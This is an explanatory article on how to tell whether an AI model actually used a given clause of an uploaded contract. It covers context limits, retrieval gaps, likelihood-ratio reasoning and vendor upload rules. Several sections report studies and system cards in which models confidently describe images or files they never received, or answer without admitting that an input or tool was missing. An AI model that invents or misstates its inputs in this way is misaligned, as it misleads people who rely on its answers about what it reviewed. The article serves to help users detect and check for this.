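# Checking whether an AI model reviewed a clause in an uploaded document

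## What must be true before a clause counts as reviewed

Checking whether an AI model reviewed a clause in an uploaded document means finding out whether that clause played any part in the model's answer. People ask models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude about contracts, insurance policies, technical manuals and company reports, often because they don't have time to read the whole file. The answer usually sounds confident and may cite a clause number. It can read as though the model had gone through the whole file even when the model had only part of it, or had the decisive passage and didn't use it.

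In an invented example, a supply agreement is 150,000 tokens long (a token is a few letters of text), or well over two hundred pages. Clause 14.2 caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees, £2 million. Schedule 6, at about token 131,000, removes the cap for data breaches. A data breach at the supplier then costs the customer £9 million. The customer uploads the agreement and asks an AI model whether the supplier's liability for the breach is capped. The model answers, "Yes, at one year's fees (clause 14.2)."

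That is wrong. The cap does not touch this loss, and a customer who trusted the answer would write off £7 million.

### What the model has to work from

Models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In English a token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The invented agreement therefore has roughly 112,000 words.

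The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can work with at once, including the question, the earlier conversation, any instructions the product adds and the reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from the text the model trained on, and gives its size as one million tokens for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which at most 922,000 can be input. The whole agreement would fit into either window several times over.

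A clause can be in an uploaded file without being in the active context, which is the text in front of the model when it writes a given answer. The software around the model determines what that text is. According to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*, ChatGPT accepts text files of up to 2 million tokens. That is about twice what GPT-6 Astra can hold, so a successful upload shows little more than that the file arrived. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes one version of the product, which puts the opening portion of a very long file straight into the active context and leaves the rest for a search system to find.

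To make a file searchable, the software splits it into chunks of a set length and stores them separately. The default in OpenAI's *Vector Stores*, a reference page for developers, is a chunk of up to 800 tokens that shares 400 tokens with the next. At that setting, the agreement becomes about 375 chunks, and a given sentence of Schedule 6 is in one or two of them. Retrieval searches the stored chunks and places the best matches in the active context. It can use semantic search, described in OpenAI's *Retrieval*, to match passages to a question by meaning even when they don't share words. But retrieval returns only some of the chunks, so it can return a rule without its exception. *SproutRAG* (2026), a paper on searching long documents, has an example very close to the invented one, in which an existing method returns a liability cap of twelve months' fees and misses the sentence that lists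 the exceptions.

The model also has a source that nobody uploaded, the large store of facts and expectations it learned in training. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* calls this parametric memory, after the parameters, or weights, that hold it. Models know a lot about contracts. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) took 119 recent contracts from EDGAR, the US securities regulator's public database, and masked one material clause in each. Six models then had to pick the parties' actual term from four options, given the surrounding contract and a short scenario. Without seeing the clause, they picked correctly 87% of the time, where random guessing would score 25%, and no model fell below 84%. When the masked clause matched the default, the figure was 93.6%. The models could also reason from the rest of the contract, so the 87% does not measure memory alone.

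### Why the wrong answer looks right

This helps explain the sentence about clause 14.2. It is fluent because models write fluently whatever their input, and because a cap at a year's fees is an ordinary commercial term that a model would predict. The citation is also correct, so anyone who opens clause 14.2 will find a cap at the amount the answer gives and may well stop checking.

The error is visible only when the answer is checked against the whole document. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) treats such errors as a separate category. An ordinary faithfulness error contradicts the text the model received, but in the cases the paper studies, the answer fits that text and the passage that would correct it is absent. In one example, a real distribution agreement defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in Exhibit A, and another clause requires the distributor to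 report unauthorized use of the Trademarks. When asked whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that is not on the list, the same model answered incorrectly without the definition and correctly with it. The reporting clause alone contains no hint that the familiar word has a narrow meaning.

### The four conditions

For Schedule 6 to do its job, the clause has to reach the active context, it has to affect the answer, the model has to understand it correctly, and the answer has to report its effect. A failure at any of these points can produce the very same sentence, "Yes, at one year's fees (clause 14.2)":

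1. *It did not reach the active context.* The model had clause 14.2 in front of it and nothing from Schedule 6.
2. *It did not affect the answer.* Schedule 6 was there, and the model answered from clause 14.2 as if the schedule were blank.
3. *The model misunderstood it.* The model took account of the exception but wrongly concluded that this incident was not a "data breach".
4. *The answer did not report it.* The model picked up the exception, treated the question as one about the general rule, and left the exception out of a one-line reply.

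*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) divides the first of these failures into searches that never find the passage and "packing failures", where the passage does not make it into the final context. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, give an example from a system they built. Someone asked which of two defendants received the longer sentence. The search found the passage with one defendant's eight-year sentence, but a later ranking step scored it too low to pass on, and the answer named the other defendant, who got four years. That answer mentioned that one defendant's sentence was missing from the context. In another of their cases, the retrieved text contained nothing about a company's fundraising in December 2018,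 and the answer stated without any such warning that the company had raised no funds that month. The same mistake in a contract review would be to report that there is no exception when the retrieved passages merely don't contain one.

The presence of a clause in the model's context does not show that it affected the answer. *A Systems-Level Analysis* found that retrieving more chunks made the right passage more likely to be present, but answer quality peaked at a moderate number of chunks and then declined. A correct answer is not enough evidence either, because models are good at guessing the content of clauses they have never seen. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) describes two imaginary systems that both score 0.60 with the documents supplied. Without the documents, one scores 0.10 and the other 0.50, so the documents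 contribute five times as much to the first system's score. Xia therefore defines the use of evidence by behaviour, as how much the answers change when the available evidence changes and everything else is held fixed.

The newest models do best at understanding, though the results depend on the task. Wu and Xiao gave GPT-6 Astra 1,244 short questions in which the prompt assigned a word a new meaning, and it followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of them. Contracts were harder. When the researchers added the relevant contract definitions to 1,500 questions, GPT-5.6 Terra still got wrong 157 of the 320 it had missed before, and it newly missed 83 it had answered correctly. Some of those questions were faulty, and some definitions pointed to exhibits the model did not have, so the figures overstate how often it simply misread the text, by an unknown amount.

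Models have made mistakes with exceptions to exceptions even when given every rule. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 failed seven of 68 scenarios built on an invented spacecraft statute, and it failed all ten further attempts at each of the seven. By April most of those failures had disappeared, with no announced change to the model. The three researchers work for a company that sells a rule engine as the alternative. Their own replication suggests that this weakness is shrinking fast. Schedule 6 is also simpler, with one rule and one exception.

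Reporting failures are the hardest of the four to call errors. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (2024) lists "incomplete" answers as a separate type of failure. These answers contain nothing false, but they leave out information that was available in the context. That may be a matter of taste in a summary, but leaving out Schedule 6 makes the answer to the customer's question false.

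### Where "reviewed" begins and ends

A clause counts as *reviewed* when it meets the first two conditions: it was in the active context, and the answer would have been different if the clause had said something different that mattered to the question.

The definition deliberately doesn't require the model to understand a clause correctly or report it fully. A lawyer who reads Schedule 6 and misconstrues it has still reviewed it, though badly, unlike one who never turned to that page. A misreading calls for a second reader or a better model, but a better model won't help if the clause never reached it, because the missing text has to be supplied. A model can therefore review a clause and still give a wrong answer. For example, if the model wrongly left Schedule 6 out of its one-line reply, but would have answered "No" had the schedule abolished the cap altogether, it still reviewed the schedule.

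Research on citations has arrived at similar conditions. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish a citation that supports a statement from one that the model relied on in making it. *Advancing ESG Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI for sustainable finance, turns this idea into three requirements: the cited document was retrieved, it supports the statement, and it causally influenced the statement. The first and third requirements correspond closely to the two conditions for review. The second has no counterpart, because a model can review a clause and have no reason to cite it.

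That last possibility raises an objection. Most clauses in a long contract have nothing to do with any given question. Suppose the question is about data breaches and Schedule 3 deals with packaging. A careful reader looks at Schedule 3, sees that it is irrelevant, and moves on. Deleting it would not change the answer. If a clause has to affect the answer to count as reviewed, it seems that nobody can review a clause and rightly find it irrelevant.

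A clause can count as reviewed even if its actual terms did not affect the answer. The test is whether the answer would have changed had the clause contained something that mattered. For example, Schedule 3 covers packaging, but a sentence could be added to it saying that the liability cap does not cover data breaches. If that addition would have changed the answer, the model reviewed the original schedule and found nothing in it about liability. If the answer would have stayed the same, the model was not taking account of Schedule 3, even if that turned out to be harmless. The same reasoning applies to a clause whose terms match what the model would have guessed. Withholding the clause may not change the answer, because the model can rely on its guess, but reversing the terms should change the answer if the model is using the clause.

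Review is therefore always relative to a question. A model may have reviewed Schedule 6 for the question about data breaches but not for one about late delivery in the same conversation. A model can also answer the same question differently on different occasions, so "would have changed" has to mean a shift in the answers it tends to give. A single pair of replies may not reveal that shift.

A clause can pass the test of effect even if the model never received it. Suppose the software didn't retrieve Schedule 3 because its text about packaging didn't resemble a question about liability. With the added sentence in place, the search might well have retrieved the schedule, and the answer might have changed. The definition therefore also requires that the clause was in the active context. This requirement matters because search sometimes misses relevant clauses, and an outside observer can't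 tell whether a clause that the search passed over was irrelevant or decisive. If search always found the clauses that mattered, it could arguably count as the review.

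## How much a fluent answer proves

People who upload a contract usually can't see what the software put in the model's active context. They have to judge from the file and the answer whether the model had a particular clause when it wrote. The answer can be very weak or very strong evidence of this, depending on how likely a model with the clause would be to give it, compared with a model without the clause.

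Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(this answer, if the model had the clause) ÷ P(this answer, if it did not)

A likelihood ratio of 1 means the answer is equally likely whether or not the model had the clause, so it isn't evidence either way. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the model had the clause, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that it didn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the odds after the answer equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

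### Ordinary terms and odd ones

Suppose the customer thinks, before reading the answer, that there is a 60% chance the model had the payment clause, which is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. The clause makes invoices payable within 30 days, and the model gives that answer. A model with the clause might get this right 95% of the time. A model without it might still answer 30 days 70% of the time, because so many contracts use that term. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.36, so the correct answer raises the odds to 2.04 and the customer's estimate from 60% to 67%.

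Suppose the agreement also has a term that hardly anyone would predict: the supplier must report a data breach within 19 hours, by telephone, to the customer's office in Leeds. The model gives all of this correctly. The chance of that is again 0.95 with the clause and, generously, 0.02 without it. The ratio is 47.5, which raises the customer's belief from 60% to about 99%. Someone who started at 10% would end at 84%, compared with 13% after the 30-day answer.

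These numbers are illustrative. The chance of a right answer with the clause is the same in both examples, so the results differ only because of how likely the model was to answer correctly without it. Fluency proves little for the same reason. Models write fluently with or without the clause, so fluent prose has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and leaves a 60% belief that the model reviewed the clause at 60%.

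For contracts, 0.70 may even be too low. Models scored 87% on the masked contract terms in *Generative Gap Filling*, and with that figure instead, the customer's belief would rise from 60% to only 62%. But those models chose from four options, which is easier than answering from scratch.

### Which details count

A detail such as "19 hours, to the Leeds office" is evidence that the model had the clause only if it matches the file. Models can produce specific details without the text, so the customer has to check the detail against the file. The 2% is the chance of guessing the actual term, which is far smaller than the chance of giving some unusual term. If the file says 48 hours and Manchester, the detail is evidence against the model having had the clause, though the model could also have misread it.

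The detail must also be hard to get from anywhere else. The 19-hour deadline might appear in a summary at the front of the agreement, in the customer's question or earlier in the conversation. If the agreement is public, the model may have trained on it. Any of these makes a correct answer more likely even if the model hasn't read the clause, which lowers the ratio.

The reader also cannot always multiply the ratios for several details together. If the agreement follows a common template, a model that guesses one standard term correctly will tend to guess the others too. For ten correct terms at 1.36 each, the true ratio in favour of the model having had the contract is then much lower than the figure of about 21 that multiplication gives.

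A match is also evidence only about the passage it comes from. The model answered the customer's question about liability with "Yes, at one year's fees (clause 14.2)". It could hardly have guessed the number 14.2, so the citation is good evidence that it had that clause, or at least another passage that mentions it. But the citation is no evidence that the model had Schedule 6, which removes the cap for data breaches.

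The plain "yes" is slight evidence that the schedules were missing. Suppose the customer hasn't read them and thinks there is a 30% chance that they contain an exception for data breaches. If the model had the whole agreement, the chance of a plain "yes" would be 95% without an exception and 5% with one, or 68% overall. If it had clause 14.2 but not the schedules, the chance would be 95% either way. The likelihood ratio is 0.68 ÷ 0.95, or 0.72, which lowers a 60% belief that the model had the schedules to 52%.

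With the same numbers, a "yes" should lower the customer's estimate of the chance that an exception exists from 30% to about 16%. If the customer knew that the model had the schedules, the estimate would fall to about 2%. Most of the reassurance that people take from such an answer therefore depends on the model having had the schedules, which the answer doesn't establish.

### Answers about images that nobody supplied

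Researchers can test how well models do without the evidence by removing it. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this with images in *Mirage*. In their first experiment, they wrote 200 questions that each referred to an image, such as what type of fracture was visible in a chest X-ray or what number was on a license plate. They sent the questions without the images and didn't mention that anything was missing. GPT-5 then checked whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The models tested included GPT-5 itself, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. On average, the models described the absent image without acknowledging that it was missing or expressing uncertainty more than 60% of the time.

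Many of the descriptions were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas license plate, BYR 3342, and counted 98 people in a crowd. GPT-5 reported kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle when neither had been shown a slide, and each cited anatomical features as support. A reader who took precision as a sign that the model had looked at a slide would have been misled by both answers.

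The models sometimes gave alarming answers instead of ordinary ones. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, with a prompt stating that an image was attached when none was. "Normal" was among the most common results, but diseases together were far more common, and they included heart attacks and melanoma. In a contract review, a model could similarly report an alarming exception it never read. A surprising finding is therefore no more trustworthy than an ordinary one until someone finds it in the file.

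The second experiment measured how often such answers are right. Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Gemini (2.5 Pro and 3 Pro) on six standard tests of image and video understanding, with the images and again without them. From the two results they calculated a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without the images ÷ accuracy with the images × 100%

GPT-5.1 correctly answered 877 of the 2,000 questions (44%) in a test of medical expertise without the images. With the images it scored 65.5%, so its mirage score, the share of its accuracy that it kept without them, was 67%. Averaged across the six tests, the models kept 70–80% of their original accuracy. The averages for individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical tests towards the top.

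The mirage score is the reciprocal of the likelihood ratio for a correct answer. If a model is right 70–80% as often without the image as with it, a correct answer has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.25 to 1.43. That would raise a 60% belief that the model had the image to between 65% and 68%. The invented 30-day payment clause has a ratio of 1.36, near the middle of the 1.25 to 1.43 range.

Some of this is luck. One of the six tests had only yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would be right half the time. The medical test had five options per question, so guessing would score 20%. Subtracting that 20% from both of GPT-5.1's results lowers the share it kept from 67% to 52%. That is still a lot for a model with no images, but the published score overstates how much of the performance came from knowledge or clues in the questions.

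A model can score well from those clues alone. Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On unseen questions from the same collection, it beat every leading model they compared, and radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. It had learned patterns in how the questions and options were written. The researchers also found that naming a test in the prompt improved Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which suggests that the test, or material like it, was in the model's training data.

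A customer's question about a private contract has no answer options and isn't part of a test collection. A model is therefore probably less likely to guess the right answer to most such questions than to questions in these benchmarks. Standard terms are the exception, because thousands of similar contracts can help a model guess them, just as patterns in a test can help it guess the answers.

The researchers then removed from three of the tests every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which was about three-quarters of the questions. On the remaining questions in a microscopy test, GPT-5.1's accuracy *with* the images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. This drop makes the model seem to use the images less than it did, because the easy questions were removed along with the guessable ones. Still, the models ranked differently on two of the three shortened tests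 than on the originals. Someone who uses guessable questions to choose a model for contract review could likewise choose the wrong one.

### Two ways to answer without looking

Telling a model that the evidence is missing and asking it to guess underestimates its chance of answering correctly without the evidence, so the model looks more dependent on the evidence than it is. Asadi and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.1 on three tests, and its accuracy was lower on all of them than when they simply left the image out. In one test of 30 academic subjects, the model did better without the warning in 23 and worse in five. This matters for removal tests, in which the tester asks the question again with the file withheld.

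The reason the two conditions differ is uncertain. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model told to guess becomes more cautious, while a model that proceeds as if the image were there also uses associations that the guessing prompt suppresses. They did not test this explanation by examining any model's internals.

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of smaller models that are open to inspection. It proposes that two separate processes produce these answers. In one, the model answers from the wording of the question and what it learned in training, without forming anything like an image. In the other, it builds an internal representation of an image that does not exist and answers from that.

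Their experiment concerned answers given *with* the image present. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in much the same words when the image was missing, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said it couldn't answer when the image was missing. They collected matched pairs, with one answer of each kind, by using lightly reworded versions of the same question about the same image. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish the two kinds using the model's internal activity.

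On radiology questions, probes that used the difference between the two answers in a pair were right about 97% of the time for one model and 96% for another. On a test whose questions contain more text, and so more clues, they were right 71% and 76% of the time. Ben-Levi and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the two processes dominate on different tests, but they call this a hypothesis and leave the causal test to later work.

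The labels also need care, because a model that gives the same answer with and without an image may have ignored the image, or may have used it and reached the answer it would have guessed anyway. The study does support the possibility that a model has the evidence and still answers much as it would without it.

For documents, the more obvious danger is that the model can fill in a missing clause from its knowledge of other contracts. Neither study tested text files, so it is unknown whether models also form something like a false internal page.

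### When models admit that nothing arrived

A model that notices missing material can say so, and developers have measured how often theirs do. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model, describes a test built from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, with all the images removed. OpenAI's older o3 model gave answers classed as deceptive 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 Thinking. In a second test, OpenAI asked questions that required web browsing and broke the browsing tool. The rates were 61% for o3 and 11% for GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with missing inputs and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them.

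Results for the next models were worse, although the problem had seemed close to being solved. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) compares GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2. When the prompt demanded a strict output format, such as a single integer, GPT-5.1 answered questions about missing charts 34.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 answered them 88.8% of the time. With looser formats, the figures were 34.1% and 54%. The rate with broken browsing tools hardly changed, at 9.4% for GPT-5.1 and 9.1% for GPT-5.2.

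OpenAI attributes the rise to GPT-5.2 putting the format instruction ahead of admitting that it couldn't answer, but this explains only part of it. GPT-5.1 did about equally well under both kinds of format, and GPT-5.2 was worse than GPT-5.1 even when the format left room for a warning. Over the same period, deception in ordinary ChatGPT traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6% by OpenAI's measure. So a model can become more honest overall while getting worse at admitting that a file is missing.

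These rates can also be used to interpret an answer that comes without a warning. Suppose a model that has the chart never claims it is missing. The likelihood ratio for an answer without a warning is then 1 divided by the rate at which the model answers when it doesn't have the chart. The results below again start from a 60% belief that the chart arrived.

| Model and output format | Answered without the chart | Likelihood ratio | 60% belief becomes |
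|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87% | 1.1 | 63% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 9% | 11.1 | 94% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, loose format | 34.1% | 2.9 | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, loose format | 54% | 1.9 | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, strict format | 88.8% | 1.1 | 63% |

The first two rows are not strictly comparable with the others. In August OpenAI reported the share of answers classed as deceptive, and in December it described the measure as whether the model attempted an answer. But the last two rows come from the same model and report. If GPT-5.2 doesn't mention a missing chart, that is modest evidence that the chart arrived when the prompt allowed it to mention one, and almost none when the prompt demanded a bare number. A customer who asks a model to "answer yes or no only" may lose the only sign that a file is missing.

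OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has newer figures for broken tools. In its test, models get a task that would normally need a search, but the search tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did. That is a large improvement, but the ratio alone doesn't show how often Astra still fails. OpenAI ran the test without the instructions its products normally include to discourage this behaviour, so ChatGPT users may see fewer failures.

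Anthropic has a test that is closer to the case of a missing contract. The *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) has a section on input hallucinations, where a model invents or misstates the contents of a file, tool result or earlier message. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the card, the test has two sets of 500 prompts. One set asks for work that needs tools the model doesn't have, such as reading a file or querying a database. Prompts in the other set refer to missing attachments or contain template placeholders that nobody filled in. "Please check the attached agreement", sent without the agreement, is a prompt of the second kind.

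*Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), a blog report on Anthropic's results, gives Claude Opus 4.7 a score of 89.5% on prompts that request an unavailable tool, which would mean it fails on roughly one in ten. The score is relevant to document review when the model has to open files through a tool, but it doesn't measure how the model handles a missing attachment.

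By September, Anthropic was reporting the problem differently. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports, from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to "hallucinate inputs", but it lists no separate test of missing attachments among its honesty evaluations. The result is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't provide a rate to use in a likelihood ratio.

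### From a missing image to a missing page

The experiments with images show that a model can give a confident, detailed and even correct answer about material it never received. The same is true of documents, as the masked contract terms showed, and contracts are, if anything, more predictable than photographs.

The conditions that made this problem worse also have close parallels in document review. Asadi and colleagues found that models reported a missing image more often in ordinary chat products than when developers called them directly, but adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" to the question removed most of that advantage. Document software may well include a similar line, along with the file's name, even when the text failed to load. Instructions meant to keep the model honest can also backfire. When the researchers told models to base their statements on the visual evidence,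 the share of confident descriptions rose, reaching 90–100% for most models, although there was no image. "Answer only from the attached contract" might have a similar effect when no contract is present, though these studies didn't test it.

The rates don't transfer to newer models or to ordinary use. Most come from models released in 2025, and some later results are higher while others are lower. The questions were also chosen to be impossible to answer without the input, and such questions are rare in practice.

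The biggest difference is that the model in all of these tests received none of the material it needed, while the model given the customer's supply agreement had clause 14.2, probably some definitions, and perhaps the whole main text. When the entire file is missing, the gap is obvious because the question refers to an agreement that isn't there. If Schedule 6 is missing, there may be no sign of it, because clause 14.2 seems to answer the question by itself.

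Less obvious gaps may be harder for a model to notice, judging by one of the GPT-5 results. AbstentionBench is a set of questions that a model should decline because they are underspecified, badly posed or impossible to answer. GPT-5 Thinking recognized 53% of them, against 44% for o3, a small improvement compared with the fall from 87% to 9% on missing charts. The comparison is only suggestive because the questions are not about documents and the two results use different measures.

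If clause 14.2 began "Subject to Schedule 6", a model without the schedule would at least have a reason to mention that it was missing, so an answer without that warning would be stronger evidence that the schedule had arrived. Many exceptions have no such cross-reference, and a model without the schedule might then give the same plain "yes" 95% of the time. In that case, even if a model with the schedule never claimed that it was missing, the absence of a warning would raise a 60% belief that the schedule had arrived to only 61%. Using GPT-5's 9% rate would have given 94%, but that rate applies when the whole file is missing. Measuring the rate for a missing page requires a test in which the model has only part of the evidence.

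## Finding out which parts of the file reached the model

A model may answer without mentioning that a page is missing, so checking what text it received is safer than inferring this from the answer. After the upload, the software converts the file to text. It may also cut the text to fit the model's input limit, search the part it cut, and shorten the conversation as it grows. Schedule 6 can be lost at any of these steps.

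### Converting the file to text

A file may store a contract in several forms, even if the contract looks like continuous text on screen, and the software doesn't always convert them all. A scanned page, for example, is a picture. Unless the software recognizes the letters or passes the picture to the model, the model receives nothing from that page.

ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations, doesn't process images embedded in files other than PDFs, according to OpenAI's guide to uploads. If someone pasted a scan of the signed Schedule 6 into the Word version of the agreement, the model would get the agreement without the schedule. Saving the file as a PDF and attaching it directly to the chat would include the scan. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may still leave out embedded images if the PDF is instead saved to a project, which is a folder shared by several conversations.

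According to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, Claude analyzes both text and images in PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only text in PDFs of 101 to 1,000 pages. Longer PDFs produce an error. Claude reads only the text in Word files and other formats. The invented agreement has about 230 pages, so Claude would miss a liability table that exists only as a picture. Splitting the PDF into three files of fewer than 100 pages each should let Claude see the table. Anthropic doesn't say there whether its software runs text recognition on longer scanned PDFs, so a fully scanned agreement might reach Claude with little or no text.

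When developers send PDFs directly to Claude, the model receives each document as both text and images, according to Anthropic's *PDF support (beta)*. Anthropic now allows 600 pages per request, or 100 if the context window is under a million tokens. The same model can therefore receive the pictures in a 230-page PDF when a developer sends it directly, but not when it arrives by another route.

ChatGPT Enterprise treats spreadsheets as a special case. It passes them to a Python program, even if they contain mostly prose, and the model sees what its code prints. Suppose the price schedule is a workbook and a note in row 240 lifts the liability cap for data breaches. If the code prints only the first ten rows, that note will not be in the active context.

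The upload guides from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft don't explain what happens to footnotes, tracked changes or table layout, and an exception can easily get lost in any of these. A Word file stores footnotes apart from the main text, so a converter that reads only the main text drops them. Losing a tracked change is worse, because it can reverse the meaning. Suppose the draft of Schedule 6 read "Clause 14.2 shall apply to a Data Breach" and a lawyer inserted "not" after "shall" with tracking on. A converter that ignores insertions would give the model the original wording, which means the opposite. Conversion can also separate a figure in a table from its column heading, so that "£2 million" no longer appears beside "per claim".

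A user can check for most of this in a few minutes by accepting or rejecting the tracked changes, saving the file as a PDF, and copying the clause from a PDF viewer into a plain text editor. If the words can't be selected, the page is a picture. If the footnote is missing or the columns have run together, the model may have received the text in the same state. A clean copy suggests that the model received the clause intact but doesn't prove it, because the vendor may use a different converter.

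### The first 110,000 tokens

According to OpenAI's guide, ChatGPT Enterprise places up to 110,000 tokens of uploaded text directly in the active context. If the files total less than that, the model gets all of them. If a single file is longer, the model gets its first 110,000 tokens, and the rest goes only to a private search index.

The supply agreement has 150,000 tokens, so the cut comes 73% of the way through. Clause 14.2 is in the main text, well before the cut, while Schedule 6 starts about 21,000 tokens after it. The model therefore receives the cap with every question, but it receives the exception only if a search returns it.

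A rule that keeps the beginning of a file works badly for contracts, because lawyers usually put the general terms first and the schedules, annexes and special conditions at the back. Unlike a novel, a contract cut off 73% of the way through can still look complete. If the schedules came first in the file, Schedule 6 would be included, but the model would see the last part of the main text only if a search retrieved it.

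### Several files share the space

When several files together exceed 110,000 tokens, the software first divides 55,000 tokens evenly among them. It then divides another 55,000 among the files that are still incomplete, in proportion to how much of each remains.

Suppose the customer uploads a main agreement of 100,000 tokens, a services manual of 60,000 and a data protection addendum of 20,000. In the first round, each file gets 18,333 tokens. That leaves 81,667, 41,667 and 1,667 tokens, or 125,000 in total. The second round's 55,000 tokens therefore cover 44% of what remains of each file.

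| File | Length | First round | Second round | Total included | Share of file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agreement | 100,000 | 18,333 | 35,933 | 54,267 | 54% |
| Services manual | 60,000 | 18,333 | 18,333 | 36,667 | 61% |
| Addendum | 20,000 | 18,333 | 733 | 19,067 | 95% |

The rule favours short files, but even the addendum loses 933 tokens, or about 700 words, which is easily enough to contain an exception. The main agreement loses far more, nearly half its text, though all of it would have fitted without the other two files.

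OpenAI specifies that it includes a single long file from the beginning, but it doesn't specify which part it takes from each of several files. If it takes the beginning of each, a clause at token 60,000 of the main agreement is in the active context when the customer uploads the agreement alone, but not when the customer adds the manual and the addendum.

### Whether the rules still hold

The guide dates from about June 2026, and OpenAI warns that its details may change without notice. Some of it is clearly old. It assumes a context window of 128,000 tokens and advises users on choosing between GPT-series and o-series models, but OpenAI had already retired o4-mini, an o-series model, from ChatGPT in February, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*. By early December, ChatGPT offered GPT-6.2, GPT-6 and GPT-5.6. Neither OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* nor the September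 update of the Enterprise page gives context windows or file rules for these models.

The limit may still apply. OpenAI still listed the guide in its Enterprise help collection beside an article on dots, a kind of agent it launched on September 29. A larger context window also doesn't necessarily leave more room for files. In June OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 Thinking a window of 256,000 tokens on all paid plans but reserved half of it for output, which left 128,000 for input, the same number assumed in the guide. The last published figure is 110,000, which is only a reasonable guess for GPT-6.2.

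For ChatGPT's other plans, OpenAI's upload guides contain no rule for allocating space, and the windows can be much smaller. In June, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed 27,000 tokens for the Instant model on the Free plan, with room for about 12 pages of input. Instructions, saved memories and the model's own reasoning take up part of the window, so the room for a file can change with the features in use. AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)* (2026), published by a company that sells a ChatGPT extension, reports OpenAI's figures for September. On the Plus plan, instant models had 54,000 tokens and reasoning models had 256,000. ChatGPT users did not get the million-token window that developers get with GPT-6 Astra. A Plus user's reasoning model could therefore have room for the whole supply agreement, but after a switch to an instant model, the window may hold only about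 a third of it.

### Claude, Gemini and Copilot

The whole agreement fits easily into the million-token window that Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists for its newest models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. If a message is too long, Claude is documented to return the error "Your message will exceed the length limit for this chat." For someone checking a contract, this is much better than having part of the text dropped without notice, because nobody can mistake an error for an answer. Anthropic's *Troubleshoot Claude error messages* advises attaching fewer or smaller files.

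In Claude's projects, by contrast, the software stops loading files whole when they approach the limit and has Claude search them instead, which expands the project's capacity by up to ten times. Claude could therefore receive the whole agreement in a small project but only be able to search it in a large one. According to Anthropic's *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) for Projects*, users see an indicator when a project is in this mode and can also see Claude using the search tool. Anthropic promises that answer quality stays the same but gives no measurements. That is doubtful for questions about exceptions, since a search can return clause 14.2 and leave out Schedule 6.

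Google's *Upload & analyze files in Gemini Apps* lists a context window of one million tokens for its AI Pro and Ultra plans, and 192,000 for the Deep Think mode. An upload that is too large can trigger the warning "Your uploads may be too large for the best results". Google says answers may then not take all of the content into account, but it doesn't say which part Gemini leaves out or whether Gemini searches the rest. Google also says that users with work accounts "might" see a message when they exceed the window, so the lack of a message doesn't prove that everything fitted.

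Microsoft's *How reference and document lengths affect Copilot responses* states that Copilot sometimes uses only the beginning of a document and ignores the rest, but it doesn't give the length at which this starts. Microsoft expects this to matter for summaries, which need the whole text, but typically not for questions about a specific topic. Although the customer's question about liability concerns a specific topic, it also needs the whole text, because a correct "yes, it is capped" requires ruling out an exception anywhere in the 230 pages.

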